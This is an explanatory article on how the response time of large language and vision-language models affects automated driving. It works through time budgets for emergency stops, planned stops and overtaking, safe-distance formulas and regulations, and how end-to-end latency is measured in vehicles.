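# Latency and safety when large language models make driving decisions

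## Where a language model sits in a car's decision loop

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and it produces its answers one piece at a time. Since 2023, researchers and car companies have used these models in automated driving. Depending on the system, the model interprets a traffic scene, chooses a manoeuvre, plans the car's path or directly controls the steering and speed. Its general knowledge can help in situations where the driving system has few recorded examples. However, each answer takes from about a tenth of a second to many seconds, and the car usually keeps moving in the meantime.

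### The loop and its rates

An automated car repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and control. Sensing turns camera images, and in many cars radar and laser (lidar) data, into an estimate of where the road and other road users are. Planning determines where the car should go over the next few seconds. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, measures how far the car has strayed from the plan, and corrects for it.

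Control is the fastest part of the loop. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) puts each control cycle, or control tick, at roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, or 10 to 50 cycles a second. Sensing and planning rates are less settled. Research systems often use ten observations a second. Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) recorded the simulated driving data for *LMDrive* at about that rate, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 model receives the car's last 16 positions at tenth-of-a-second intervals, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Planning rates vary more, partly because "planning" covers both choosing a manoeuvre and working out the path to carry it out.

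Choosing a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, yielding or stopping, is a tactical decision. Suppose a car comes up behind a tractor on a two-lane road. The decision to overtake holds for several seconds. A trajectory expresses that decision as a series of planned (x, y) positions, each for a fixed future moment. The controller then makes dozens of small corrections to keep the car on the trajectory, each setting the steering angle, throttle and brake for one instant. In LMDrive, the language model predicts the positions, and two conventional feedback controllers, one for heading and one for speed, convert them into steering, throttle and brake values.

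A tactical decision can be infrequent and still urgent. A car can keep following a tractor for a while if the decision to overtake comes late, but it can't wait when a child runs into the road. So how often a component normally updates does not determine how much delay is acceptable.

### What goes in, what comes out, and how developers test it

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 splits the coordinate 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", an example from Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Driver*. The model generates one token, adds it to the input and runs again for the next, so the answer time grows with the length of the answer. As a rough model:

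T ≈ T_input + n × t_token

Here T_input is the time to process the prompt and any images, n is the number of output tokens, and t_token is the time per output token. A GPT-Driver plan has six points with two coordinates each. At three tokens per coordinate, the coordinates take 36 tokens, not counting punctuation or any written reasoning.

A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output driving actions or a trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this output as a = H(F(x)). The input x contains the camera images, any instruction in words, and the car's speed and heading. F is the VLM, and H is an "action head" that converts the VLM's internal result into an action. H can be the model's ordinary text output or a separate network that produces numbers directly.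 Alpamayo 1 has one decoder that writes out reasoning and a second that generates steering and acceleration.

Latency is the time between an input and the output computed from it. It differs from rate, since a system that starts a new calculation every tenth of a second can deliver ten plans a second even if each is based on input half a second old. For a vehicle, end-to-end latency is more useful. This is the time from the capture of the newest camera frame to a finished plan, including every step before and after the model call, but not the time the brakes or steering then need to respond.

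Developers test driving models in two ways. An open-loop test uses recorded driving, so the model's output does not change what happens next, and the score usually measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car and so changes the next camera image. Shao and colleagues argue that open-loop tests leave out how small errors accumulate. These tests also leave out latency unless the tester adds it, because a plan scores the same whether it took eight seconds or eighty milliseconds to compute. Even a closed-loop test leaves out latency if the simulation pauses while the model computes.

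### From GPT-Driver to production cars

This line of work began in autumn 2023, when Mao and colleagues treated planning as text generation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to read a written description of nearby objects and write a three-second trajectory. They tested it open-loop and could not measure the model's own computing time through OpenAI's interface. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) ran closed-loop in a simple motorway simulator, where the model picked one of five actions (speed up, hold speed, slow down, change lane left or right) once per simulated second. LMDrive followed in December, using camera and lidar input in CARLA, a widely used town-driving simulator. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from the robotaxi company Waymo, built on a model like Google's Gemini to map raw camera images directly to trajectories. By late 2025, Nvidia had used Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action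 (VLA) model that writes out its reasoning, to drive on city streets. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on September 22, 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

### Why developers want one

The main reason to put a language model in the decision loop is to handle rare scenes. Wen and colleagues give the example of a truck that is about to lose its cargo. A human driver keeps a distance out of common sense, whereas a system that learns only from driving data needs many similar recordings. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) add in *LLM4AD* that a language model can draw on written traffic rules and accident reports, and can explain a decision in plain words. They say it can also act on a vague request, such as a passenger's "I do not want my friends to wait for me."

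There is some evidence that a language model's general knowledge helps it drive. Mao and colleagues trained GPT-Driver and UniAD, a neural planner without a language model, on 1% of the available scenes. GPT-Driver's planned positions were on average 1.89 metres from the human driver's, against 5.37 metres for UniAD. With all the training data, the distances were 0.84 and 1.03 metres, and GPT-Driver's plans had the higher collision rate (0.44% against 0.31%). General knowledge therefore seems to make up for missing driving data, and to matter less where driving data are plentiful. That comparison was open-loop, but Shao and colleagues tested LMDrive in closed-loop simulation. They replaced its pre-trained language model with an untrained network of the same size and gave it the same driving data. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for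 infractions, fell from 36.2 to 10.7.

Written reasoning itself appears to improve driving. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA (2025) compared its model with a version that outputs only a trajectory. The reasoning model's planning accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12% higher, and in closed-loop simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Instructions can also help. When LMDrive received short verbal warnings, such as a notice of pedestrians ahead, its collisions with other vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre. These warnings need a source, which in the simulator was the test program.

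Other results show the limits of using language models to drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that language made a difference on only a small fraction of routes, where it could greatly improve or greatly degrade the driving. General knowledge is also not enough for driving. Without worked examples in its prompt, DiLu's model typically crashed within the first five decisions of a thirty-decision run. A model's explanations are useful to an engineer only if the car acts on them. NVIDIA needed a separate stage of training to align reasoning with trajectory, which improved their agreement by 37%, so a plausible written reason does not prove that the car moved for that reason.

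### Four roles

How quickly the model has to answer depends on its place in the loop. It can work outside the car as an offline teacher, supplying examples or internal features from which a smaller network learns. In this process, called distillation, the large model's slowness slows only training. Guo and Su cite Orion-Lite, a vision-only network of 0.1 billion parameters that learned from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model (VLA) and outscored it on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

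When a large model is distilled into a smaller one, the smaller model's latency still counts, and some of these smaller models still generate text. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) distills a large model into a smaller one for GPT-Driver's task, but the smaller model still writes down the notable objects, their likely effects and a decision before it outputs six waypoints. XPeng is also distilling its flagship VLA into a lighter version for cars with older chips, with the first release planned for December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026). Developers should therefore ask what runs in the car when a system is said to use a language model "only in training".

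The model can serve as an occasional adviser, running in the vehicle while a conventional planner does the driving. In DriveVLM, for example, a fine-tuned VLM proposes a decision and a coarse trajectory, and the planner refines both. The control loop does not have to wait for the model, so an answer may take many ticks, provided it still fits the scene when the planner uses it. The staleness of a decision is the age of the information behind it when the car carries it out. Some advisers run only on demand. DualDriveVLA, another system in Guo and Su's survey, calls its language module in about 15% of scenarios, which saves computation but makes the car depend on a trigger to recognise the hard ones.

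Waymo divides the work similarly. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and a VLM that handles complex scenes. Waymo (2026) describes the same split between real-time control and slow deliberation. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said of the fast component that "milliseconds really matter", giving the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car.

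A planner has a stricter deadline, because every new trajectory has to come from the model. Alpamayo-R1 writes a short chain of reasoning and then outputs 64 points a tenth of a second apart, with a latency of 99 milliseconds in road tests. If one answer is late, the controller can keep following the previous trajectory, but that trajectory doesn't account for anything that has changed since, such as a cyclist swerving. At GPT-Driver's three tokens per coordinate, 64 points with two coordinates each would take 384 tokens. NVIDIA uses a separate trajectory decoder partly because waypoints written as text are too slow to generate.

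In the last role, the model drives the car. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the steering and speed of a Toyota Corolla on a cone course in a parking lot. The car follows each command until a new one replaces it, and brakes if the command expires first. No planner corrects the course in the meantime, so any delay directly affects where the car goes. The driving software openpilot runs a faster loop that converts the requested steering into torque on the wheel, but it does not check whether the command still makes sense.

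### Text takes time, and the car is moving

Guo and Su estimate that one VLM answer takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds on typical onboard hardware. A control tick lasts 20 to 100 milliseconds, so the car goes through 5 to 100 ticks before the answer is ready. In that time it travels 7 to 28 metres at 50 km/h, and twice as far at 100 km/h.

DiLu's model had to decide once per simulated second, but each decision took 5 to 10 seconds, including the round trip to OpenAI's servers. The experiment worked because the simulator advances only when the program requests the next step. On a real motorway at 100 km/h, the car would have travelled 140 to 280 metres before the model responded. Later models are much faster, with Alpamayo-R1 taking 99 milliseconds, but each additional token of reasoning still adds to the delay, as in the formula above.

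Developers most want the model's reasoning in unusual scenes, but the time available to react varies widely among them. A badly loaded truck may be in view for half a minute. The object behind Dolgov's parked car appears without warning, and a correct answer two seconds later is useless. The acceptable latency therefore depends on the car's speed, the distance to the hazard and the manoeuvre the car still has to complete.

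## How much time stopping and overtaking allow

Every driving decision has a time budget, the longest delay after which the car can still complete the manoeuvre safely. An engineer can calculate this budget from speeds, distances and braking before choosing a model. Four decisions need separate budgets: stopping for something that appears suddenly, stopping for something visible well in advance, starting to overtake, and aborting an overtake.

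### Emergency stops

A car that has to stop keeps its speed until the brakes act, and then slows down. With speed v, response time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d_stop = v·t + v²/(2a)

The response time runs from the moment the hazard becomes visible until the brakes take hold, so it includes more than the model's latency.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the car brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 12.1 m while braking. The table shows the outcome for three delays similar to those that later sections report for driving models.

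| Response time | Distance before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 s | 2.4 m | Stops after 14.4 m |
| 0.72 s | 10.0 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h |
| 3.4 s | 47.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking |

The impact speed in the second row is √(v² − 2a(d − v·t)), where d is the distance to the pedestrian. Setting the stopping distance equal to d gives the budget:

t_max = d/v − v/(2a)

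For this pedestrian, t_max is 0.57 s. It falls quickly as speed rises, because a faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and needs more road to brake. At 30 km/h it is 1.9 s, and at 60 km/h it is 0.16 s. Above about 64 km/h, the car cannot stop in time even if it responds instantly. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², t_max at 50 km/h falls to 0.05 s.

The language model gets only part of this time, because brakes need a moment to reach full force. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, includes a model driver whose braking takes 0.6 s to build up. If the car's brakes were equally slow, 0.28 s of the 0.57 s would remain for the language model.

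The pedestrian may also appear just after the camera has captured the frame that the model is working on. If the model finishes each answer before starting the next, nearly one full latency can pass before it starts an answer that takes the pedestrian into account, and finishing that answer takes another full latency. The worst-case delay is about twice the latency, so 0.28 s allows a latency of only 0.14 s. Alpamayo-R1's latency of 0.099 s would be short enough, but the half a second or more that Guo and Su estimate for a typical onboard VLM would not.

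### Planned stops

When the car sees the obstacle from far away, a late decision first costs comfort. The deceleration needed after a delay t is

a_needed = v²/(2(d − v·t))

*You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025), a study of overtaking on country roads, cites research that puts comfortable braking below 2.61 m/s² and critical braking above 4.24 m/s². It also gives 250 m as the range of current car cameras. If a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary queue at that distance, it has 3.7 s to decide before it must start braking, because stopping at 2.6 m/s² takes 148 m. After 5 s it would have to brake at 3.5 m/s², and after 6 s at 4.6 m/s², which is in the critical range. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² could still avoid the queue after a delay of 7.3 s, but a driver close behind might not be able to stop.

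A VLM that answers in two or three seconds can therefore make this decision if the car detects the queue early enough. At 130 km/h, a comfortable stop takes the full 250 m and leaves no time for the decision. If a bend hides the queue until it is 80 m away, a car at 100 km/h must begin an emergency stop within 1.1 s.

### The safe distance to the car ahead

A car that follows another has to be ready for it to brake suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas that defines how much distance this takes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. Their minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

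d_min = [ v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_brake,min) − v_f²/(2·a_brake,max) ]₊

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the highest acceleration the rear car may apply during that time.
- a_brake,min is the deceleration that the rear car guarantees afterwards.
- a_brake,max is the hardest braking the formula assumes for the front car.
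- The brackets with the plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates while it is still reacting. The introductory paper *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car may do anything during the response time, and maximum acceleration is the worst case. This assumption is quite realistic for a car waiting for a language model, since the car may still be following an earlier plan to speed up.

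The response time therefore appears in three terms, and a longer delay increases the safe distance by more than the distance driven during the delay. Each extra second adds approximately (v_r + ρ·a_accel)·(1 + a_accel/a_brake,min) metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no values for the accelerations and argue that regulators should set them. The examples here use a_accel = 2 m/s², a_brake,min = 5 m/s² and a_brake,max = 8 m/s². With both cars at 100 km/h, an extra second of delay adds about 40 m to the safe distance, while a car at constant speed covers 28 m in that second.

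In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) measured two response times that can be used in the formula. They made an object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the car's reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 s when it planned its trajectory on board and within 0.450 s when a server did the planning over a wireless link. These times exclude the delays that sensors and object detection would add in a real car.

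| Response time | Minimum distance at 100 km/h | As a time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.319 s | 41.5 m | 1.5 s |
| 0.450 s | 46.7 m | 1.7 s |
| 2 s (a slow VLM) | 112 m | 4.0 s |

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* compares the formula with the gap of two to three seconds that new drivers learn to keep. At 100 km/h, this is 56 to 83 m. With the accelerations assumed here, those gaps are long enough for response times of about 0.67 and 1.3 s. A car that relies entirely on a VLM with a two-second delay to react would need a larger gap than most drivers leave, and other cars would keep moving into it. Preventing the car from accelerating while it waits for an answer would help, because with a_accel = 0 the distance needed for a two-second delay falls from 112 to 84 m.

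Assuming a high maximum braking rate for the front car (a_brake,max) makes the guarantee hold in more situations but leads to very timid driving. If that rate were infinite, the car behind would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary.

Dehler and colleagues used the 99th percentile of response time because a typical response time would make the safe distance too short. At ten cycles a second, a response still takes longer than that about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. The argument is weaker for a language model, which may produce longer answers throughout a complicated scene and so be late several times in a row.

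### Starting an overtake

On a two-lane road, the gap to an oncoming car shrinks at the sum of both speeds. Take a car at 100 km/h that passes a truck at 80 km/h and has to gain 70 m on it. This is enough for a 16.5 m truck, a 4.5 m car and about 24.5 m of space both before and after passing. At a speed difference of 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), the manoeuvre takes

70 m / 5.56 m/s ≈ 12.6 s

The car travels 350 m in that time, and an oncoming car at 100 km/h covers another 350 m. Bauske and Fleig add a margin of 1.5 s between the two cars when the overtaking ends, which is 83 m here. The car therefore needs a gap of about 783 m when it pulls out, and each second of delay uses up 56 m of it.

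Suppose the model receives an image in which the oncoming car is 900 m away, and it correctly answers that the gap is large enough. If the answer takes 0.72 s, the gap is 860 m when it arrives, and the car can still overtake with more than the full margin. If the answer takes 3.4 s, which exceeds the 2.1 s budget, the gap is down to 711 m and the two cars would be only 11 m apart at the end of the manoeuvre. By then the answer is no longer correct, although it was correct when the image was taken.

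A late decision to overtake is dangerous only if the car pulls out without measuring the gap again.

Two of the assumptions above are favourable. A car that has been following the truck at 80 km/h must first accelerate, which at 2.4 m/s² adds 1.2 s to the manoeuvre and 58 m to the gap it needs. Oncoming drivers may also exceed the limit. For a limit of 100 km/h, Bauske and Fleig allow for an oncoming car at 124 km/h. At that speed, each second of delay shortens the available gap by 62 m, and the original manoeuvre, including the margin, needs almost 880 m.

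In road design, passing sight distance is the length of road a driver must see to overtake safely. Bauske and Fleig cite distances of up to 900 m, far beyond the 250 m range of car sensors. They therefore did not try to automate overtaking. Their assistant uses map data to warn when the driver cannot see far enough, and the driver still has to check for oncoming traffic. A language model that relies on the same sensors has the same limit, however quickly it answers.

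Delay matters less when overtaking on a motorway, because the relevant car approaches from behind. The United Nations regulation generally forbids an automated lane change that would force this car to brake at more than 3 m/s². It allows 0.4 s before that braking starts if the automated car has detected the approaching car for at least a second during its own sideways movement, and 1.4 s otherwise. The gap between the cars must not fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second. If the approaching car drives at 130 km/h and the automated car at 100 km/h, these rules require a gap of 43 or 51 m, depending on the time allowed before braking. A second of delay uses up 8 m of that gap, compared with 56 m on the two-lane road.

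### Aborting an overtake

New information can arrive after a car has pulled out to overtake, so *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues, 2022) presents a decision system trained to follow, overtake or abort. In simulations with an oncoming car, the ability to abort lowered the collision rate.

Bauske and Fleig place the point of no return where the centres of the two vehicles are level. In the example, the car reaches this point after 6.3 s, halfway through the manoeuvre. To finish overtaking, it then needs 350 m between itself and the oncoming car, or 433 m with the margin.

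Now suppose an oncoming car enters the 250 m sensor range at that moment. The overtaking car cannot finish in time, so it has to brake and drop back behind the truck. If it brakes at 5 m/s² and leaves a gap of 10 m to the truck, this takes 4.2 s. In that time it travels 72 m and the oncoming car 116 m, which leaves about 61 m between them. At a closing speed of 56 m/s, that distance would allow a delay of 1.1 s. But the car moves further past the truck while it waits for a decision and then has to drop back further, so the decision can take only about 0.9 s, without any safety margin. At the gentler 3.3 m/s² that Bauske and Fleig assume for braking at the end of an overtake, the car could not get back in time even with an instant decision.

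If there is no room behind the truck, both approaching cars have to brake. A second RSS formula covers this case by adding the response and braking distances of both cars. With both cars at 100 km/h and the accelerations assumed earlier, the safe distance is 179 m for a response time of 0.319 s and 190 m for 0.450 s. A range of 250 m allows a response time of about 1.2 s if the other driver reacts as quickly.

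A model can therefore be fast enough to suggest an overtake but too slow to abort it. Before the car pulls out, a faster system has to be ready to decide whether to abort. A later section describes how such a system works.

### Human drivers and the regulations

The United Nations regulation contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help to judge whether a person could have prevented a given crash. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 s to assess the risk and a further 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

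The modelled human driver could not avoid the pedestrian in the first example. The car would travel 16 m before braking began and need about 33 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. A car that responds in 0.72 s does better, but that is a weak argument for calling 0.72 s safe. A careful driver who notices someone at the kerb may slow down before the person steps out. The regulation also requires this kind of anticipation, so comparing reaction times alone overstates how well the machine performs.

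The modelled reaction times may also be too long. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both models to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three situations where they had avoided a crash. The 1.15 s before braking is best treated as a benchmark for approval, since a good driver in real danger may react sooner.

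For cars that cut in, the regulation is stricter. The system must avoid a collision when the time to collision, which is the time until the cars would meet at their present speeds, is greater than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

v_rel is the speed difference, and the expression is the stopping-distance formula divided by speed. The first term is the time allowed for braking at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 s covers everything before braking. If the automated car is 20 km/h faster, it has to cope with a car that cuts in 0.81 s ahead, or about 4.5 m. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before the cut-in, so a system that notices the first movement has slightly more than a second in total before it must brake.

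The regulation also sets minimum gaps to the car in front, rising from 1.0 s at walking pace to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. At these gaps, the automated car must avoid a collision even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. With the RSS accelerations assumed above, the 26.7 m gap at 60 km/h allows a response time of 0.67 s. Handing control to the driver does not make up for a slow model, because the system normally has to wait at least 10 s after the request before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre, far longer than any of the urgent time budgets.

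Planned US rules would require automatic emergency braking to intervene at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. The road safety regulator NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). A car braking at 8 m/s² from 72 km/h takes 25 m to stop, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 2 m. To stop for a pedestrian, a car that responds in 0.17 s has to detect the person from 29 m away, and a car that responds in 0.72 s has to do so from 40 m.

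Regulation 157 covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so it sets no time budget for overtaking against oncoming cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft of those rules relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and set no single performance figure (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Developers therefore have to derive and defend their own time budgets.

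### Budgets for the four decisions

Each budget below covers the whole response time, from when the hazard or gap becomes visible until the car acts. An asterisk marks an assumed value. The 250 m sensor range, the comfortable braking limit and the 1.5 s overtaking margin come from Bauske and Fleig.

| Decision | Situation | Budget | Result of a late decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Pedestrian 20 m* ahead, car at 50 km/h*, braking at 8 m/s²* | 0.57 s, or 0.28 s if the brakes take 0.6 s* to build up | Collision |
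| Emergency stop behind another car | Both at 100 km/h*, gap of 2 s*, RSS accelerations of 2, 5 and 8 m/s²* | 0.67 s | Possible collision if the car ahead brakes fully |
| Planned stop | Queue visible at 250 m, car at 100 km/h*, comfortable braking at 2.6 m/s² | 3.7 s | Harder braking, then a collision after 7.3 s if the car can brake at 8 m/s²* |
| Starting an overtake | Oncoming car 900 m* away, both cars at 100 km/h*, truck at 80 km/h*, 70 m* to gain, 1.5 s margin | 2.1 s | A missed opportunity if the car checks the gap again, otherwise a possible head-on collision |
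| Aborting an overtake | Same speeds*, oncoming car appears at 250 m when the vehicles are level*, braking at 5 m/s²*, 10 m* gap behind the truck | 0.9 s | Possible head-on collision |

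## Measuring latency in the vehicle

To use the time budgets above, an engineer has to know the car's end-to-end latency. Most published latencies cover only the model's computing time, which can be a small part of the total. On one test van, the planner took 0.06 s to compute each plan but delivered it about 0.8 s after the cameras captured the images.

### The stages of end-to-end latency

For a driving model that writes text, the end-to-end latency is approximately

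T = T_camera + T_encode + T_prefill + n × t_token + T_trajectory + T_publish

- T_camera is the time to capture an image, transfer it to the computer and convert it to the model's format, including any wait before the model starts.
- T_encode is the time a vision network needs to turn the images into a form that the language model can process.
- T_prefill is the time the language model needs to read the encoded images and the written prompt.
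- n × t_token is the time to generate n tokens one by one.
- T_trajectory is the time a separate decoder needs to produce the trajectory.
- T_publish is the time to convert the plan and pass it to the controller.

Some models have no separate trajectory decoder. The model in *Factor Drive* (Huang, She et al., 2026) generates its reasoning, a manoeuvre and then the trajectory as one sequence of tokens, so its waypoints add to n.

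In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed the four middle stages for Alpamayo 1.5, a newer, 10-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), encoding took 87 ms, prefill 165 ms, about 15 tokens of reasoning 272 ms, and the trajectory 193 ms. The total was 717 ms, excluding the camera and publishing.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured latency on a full-size electric van, including the stages outside the model call. One of the models tested was DriveVA, a video world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop. Its median latency was 1.50 s, of which the model call took 1.03 s. Preparing the camera frame before the call took 0.12 s, and further image processing and publishing took 0.34 s, so almost a third of the latency came from outside the model.

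Each plan continued to get older while it was in use. The software sampled a frame every 0.5 s and started a new plan only from a frame sampled after the previous calculation had ended, so new plans arrived 1.5 s apart. A plan that is 1.50 s old on arrival and stays in use for another 1.5 s has an average age of 2.25 s during use, which agrees with the measured median of 2.26 s. At 50 km/h, a car travels 31 m in that time.

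The planner with the 0.06 s computing time was LTF, a conventional neural network that uses three cameras. About 0.7 s passed before it could start computing, mostly because the frame from one side camera arrived late, so a faster model would barely have shortened the total delay. LTF still delivered a new plan every 0.09 s, and an engineer who measured only how often plans arrived would have missed the delay.

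When a model uses several frames, the measured latency depends on which frame the measurement starts from. For DriveVLA-W0, another model on the van, the 95th-percentile latency was 1.0 s from the newest frame and 2.0 s from the older of its two frames. The newest frame is the right starting point for a pedestrian who has just appeared, although the model may need both frames to judge how fast the pedestrian is moving.

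### Why each token takes time

To generate one token, the GPU reads practically all of the model's weights from its memory. It has to read them again for the next token, which depends on the one before. The arithmetic for each weight is only a multiplication and an addition, so the GPU spends most of the time waiting for data. The time per token is therefore roughly the size of the weights divided by the memory bandwidth:

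t_token ≈ P × b / B

P is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter, and B the bandwidth in bytes per second. Prefill is limited by the GPU's computing speed instead of bandwidth, because the whole prompt is known in advance and one pass through the weights can process thousands of tokens.

The table applies the formula to two models with 2 bytes per parameter, on a GPU with an assumed bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s.

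| | 10 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 20 GB | 4 GB |
| Time per token | 20 ms | 4 ms |
| 15 tokens (a short line of reasoning) | 0.3 s | 0.06 s |
| 100 tokens (a paragraph) | 2 s | 0.4 s |
| 384 tokens (64 waypoints written as text) | 7.7 s | 1.5 s |

The emergency stop at 50 km/h has a time budget of 0.57 s. Even if every other stage and the brakes took no time, the larger model could generate at most 28 tokens within that budget, and the smaller model at most 142.

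Real systems are slower than the formula predicts. Li and colleagues measured 17.7 ms per token for Alpamayo 1.5. Removing pauses in which the GPU waited for instructions cut this to 11.2 ms with the same weights, so more than a third of the original time was overhead.

A smaller model can be slower overall. On an RTX A6000, an older workstation GPU, Huang and colleagues measured 4.07 s for the 3-billion-parameter Curious-VLA and 0.96 s for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. The most likely reason is that Curious-VLA writes much longer answers.

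### Median, 95th percentile and maximum

In *LSRE* (2025), Cheng, Zhou and colleagues compared a small risk detector that runs in the car with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which they queried 100 times over the internet. GPT-5-mini's median response time was 2.9 s, meaning half the responses were faster. The 95th percentile was 3.7 s, so about five of the 100 responses took longer.

The slow responses matter most for safety because a hazard can coincide with any of them. If a car makes ten plans a second and 5% are late, one is late every two seconds on average. A single late plan may be tolerable if the next arrives on time, but a language model can be late several times in a row, especially if it adapts the length of its reasoning to the scene, as FactorDrive does.

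Measurements on the van's computer suggest how much written reasoning can add to tail latency. With no other program running, Alpamayo 1.5, whose reasoning length depends on the image, had a median latency of 1.34 s and a 95th percentile of 2.29 s. DriveVA, which does not write out reasoning, had a median of 0.947 s and a 95th percentile of 0.949 s.

To find a percentile of the total latency, the engineer has to record the capture time of each frame, carry it through to the finished plan and calculate the percentile from the total times. Adding the percentiles of the individual stages does not reliably give the same result, because the stages may be slow at different moments, or slow together when the computer is busy.

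Even a very long test does not establish a maximum latency. Suppose N independent plans all meet the deadline. If the true probability of a late plan is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, the highest probability compatible with the test at 95% confidence. On the van, the planner Latent-WAM produced all 2,870 plans within 1.2 s. The true rate of late plans could still be as high as about 0.1%, which at ten plans a second means one late plan every minute and a half on average.

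This calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. ReCogDrive, a 2-billion-parameter VLA, had a 95th-percentile latency of 0.64 s when it ran alone on the van's computer. With the van's standard programs also running, including three display tools, its median latency rose to 1.33 s, more than twice the earlier 95th percentile.

Guaranteeing a maximum latency requires limiting the causes of delay. Even with a cap on the number of output tokens, the time per token can grow if other programs compete for the GPU, so the engineer also has to reserve computing time and establish the worst-case latency of every other stage. Alternatively, a timer can trigger a fallback if the model takes too long, which limits the car's response time even though the model's latency remains unbounded.

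### Published latencies and their hardware

The figures below are medians where the source gives a percentile. Except for the cloud call, they cover the model's computation and leave out most of the camera and publishing stages.

| System | Latency | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four conventional planners | 63–85 ms | RTX A6000 | Huang and colleagues, TRIAGE |
| AutoMoT, all parts recomputed | 117 ms | RTX 5090 | Huang and colleagues, AutoMoT |
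| SimLingo | 430 ms | RTX 5090 | Huang and colleagues, AutoMoT |
| SimLingo | 598 ms | RTX A6000 | Huang and colleagues, TRIAGE |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | RTX PRO 6000 | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 959 ms | RTX A6000 | Huang and colleagues, TRIAGE |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 3,770 ms | Jetson Thor | Li and colleagues |
| Curious-VLA | 4,067 ms | RTX A6000 | Huang and colleagues, TRIAGE |
| OpenEMMA | 7,683 ms | RTX 5090 | Huang and colleagues, AutoMoT |
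| GPT-5-mini in the cloud | 2,917 ms | Remote server, network included | Cheng and colleagues |

Alpamayo 1.5, producing one trajectory per plan, takes five times as long on Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, as on the RTX PRO 6000. If the model produces six trajectories for a later component to choose from, the latency rises to 2.6 s on the RTX PRO 6000 and 14.6 s on Jetson Thor.

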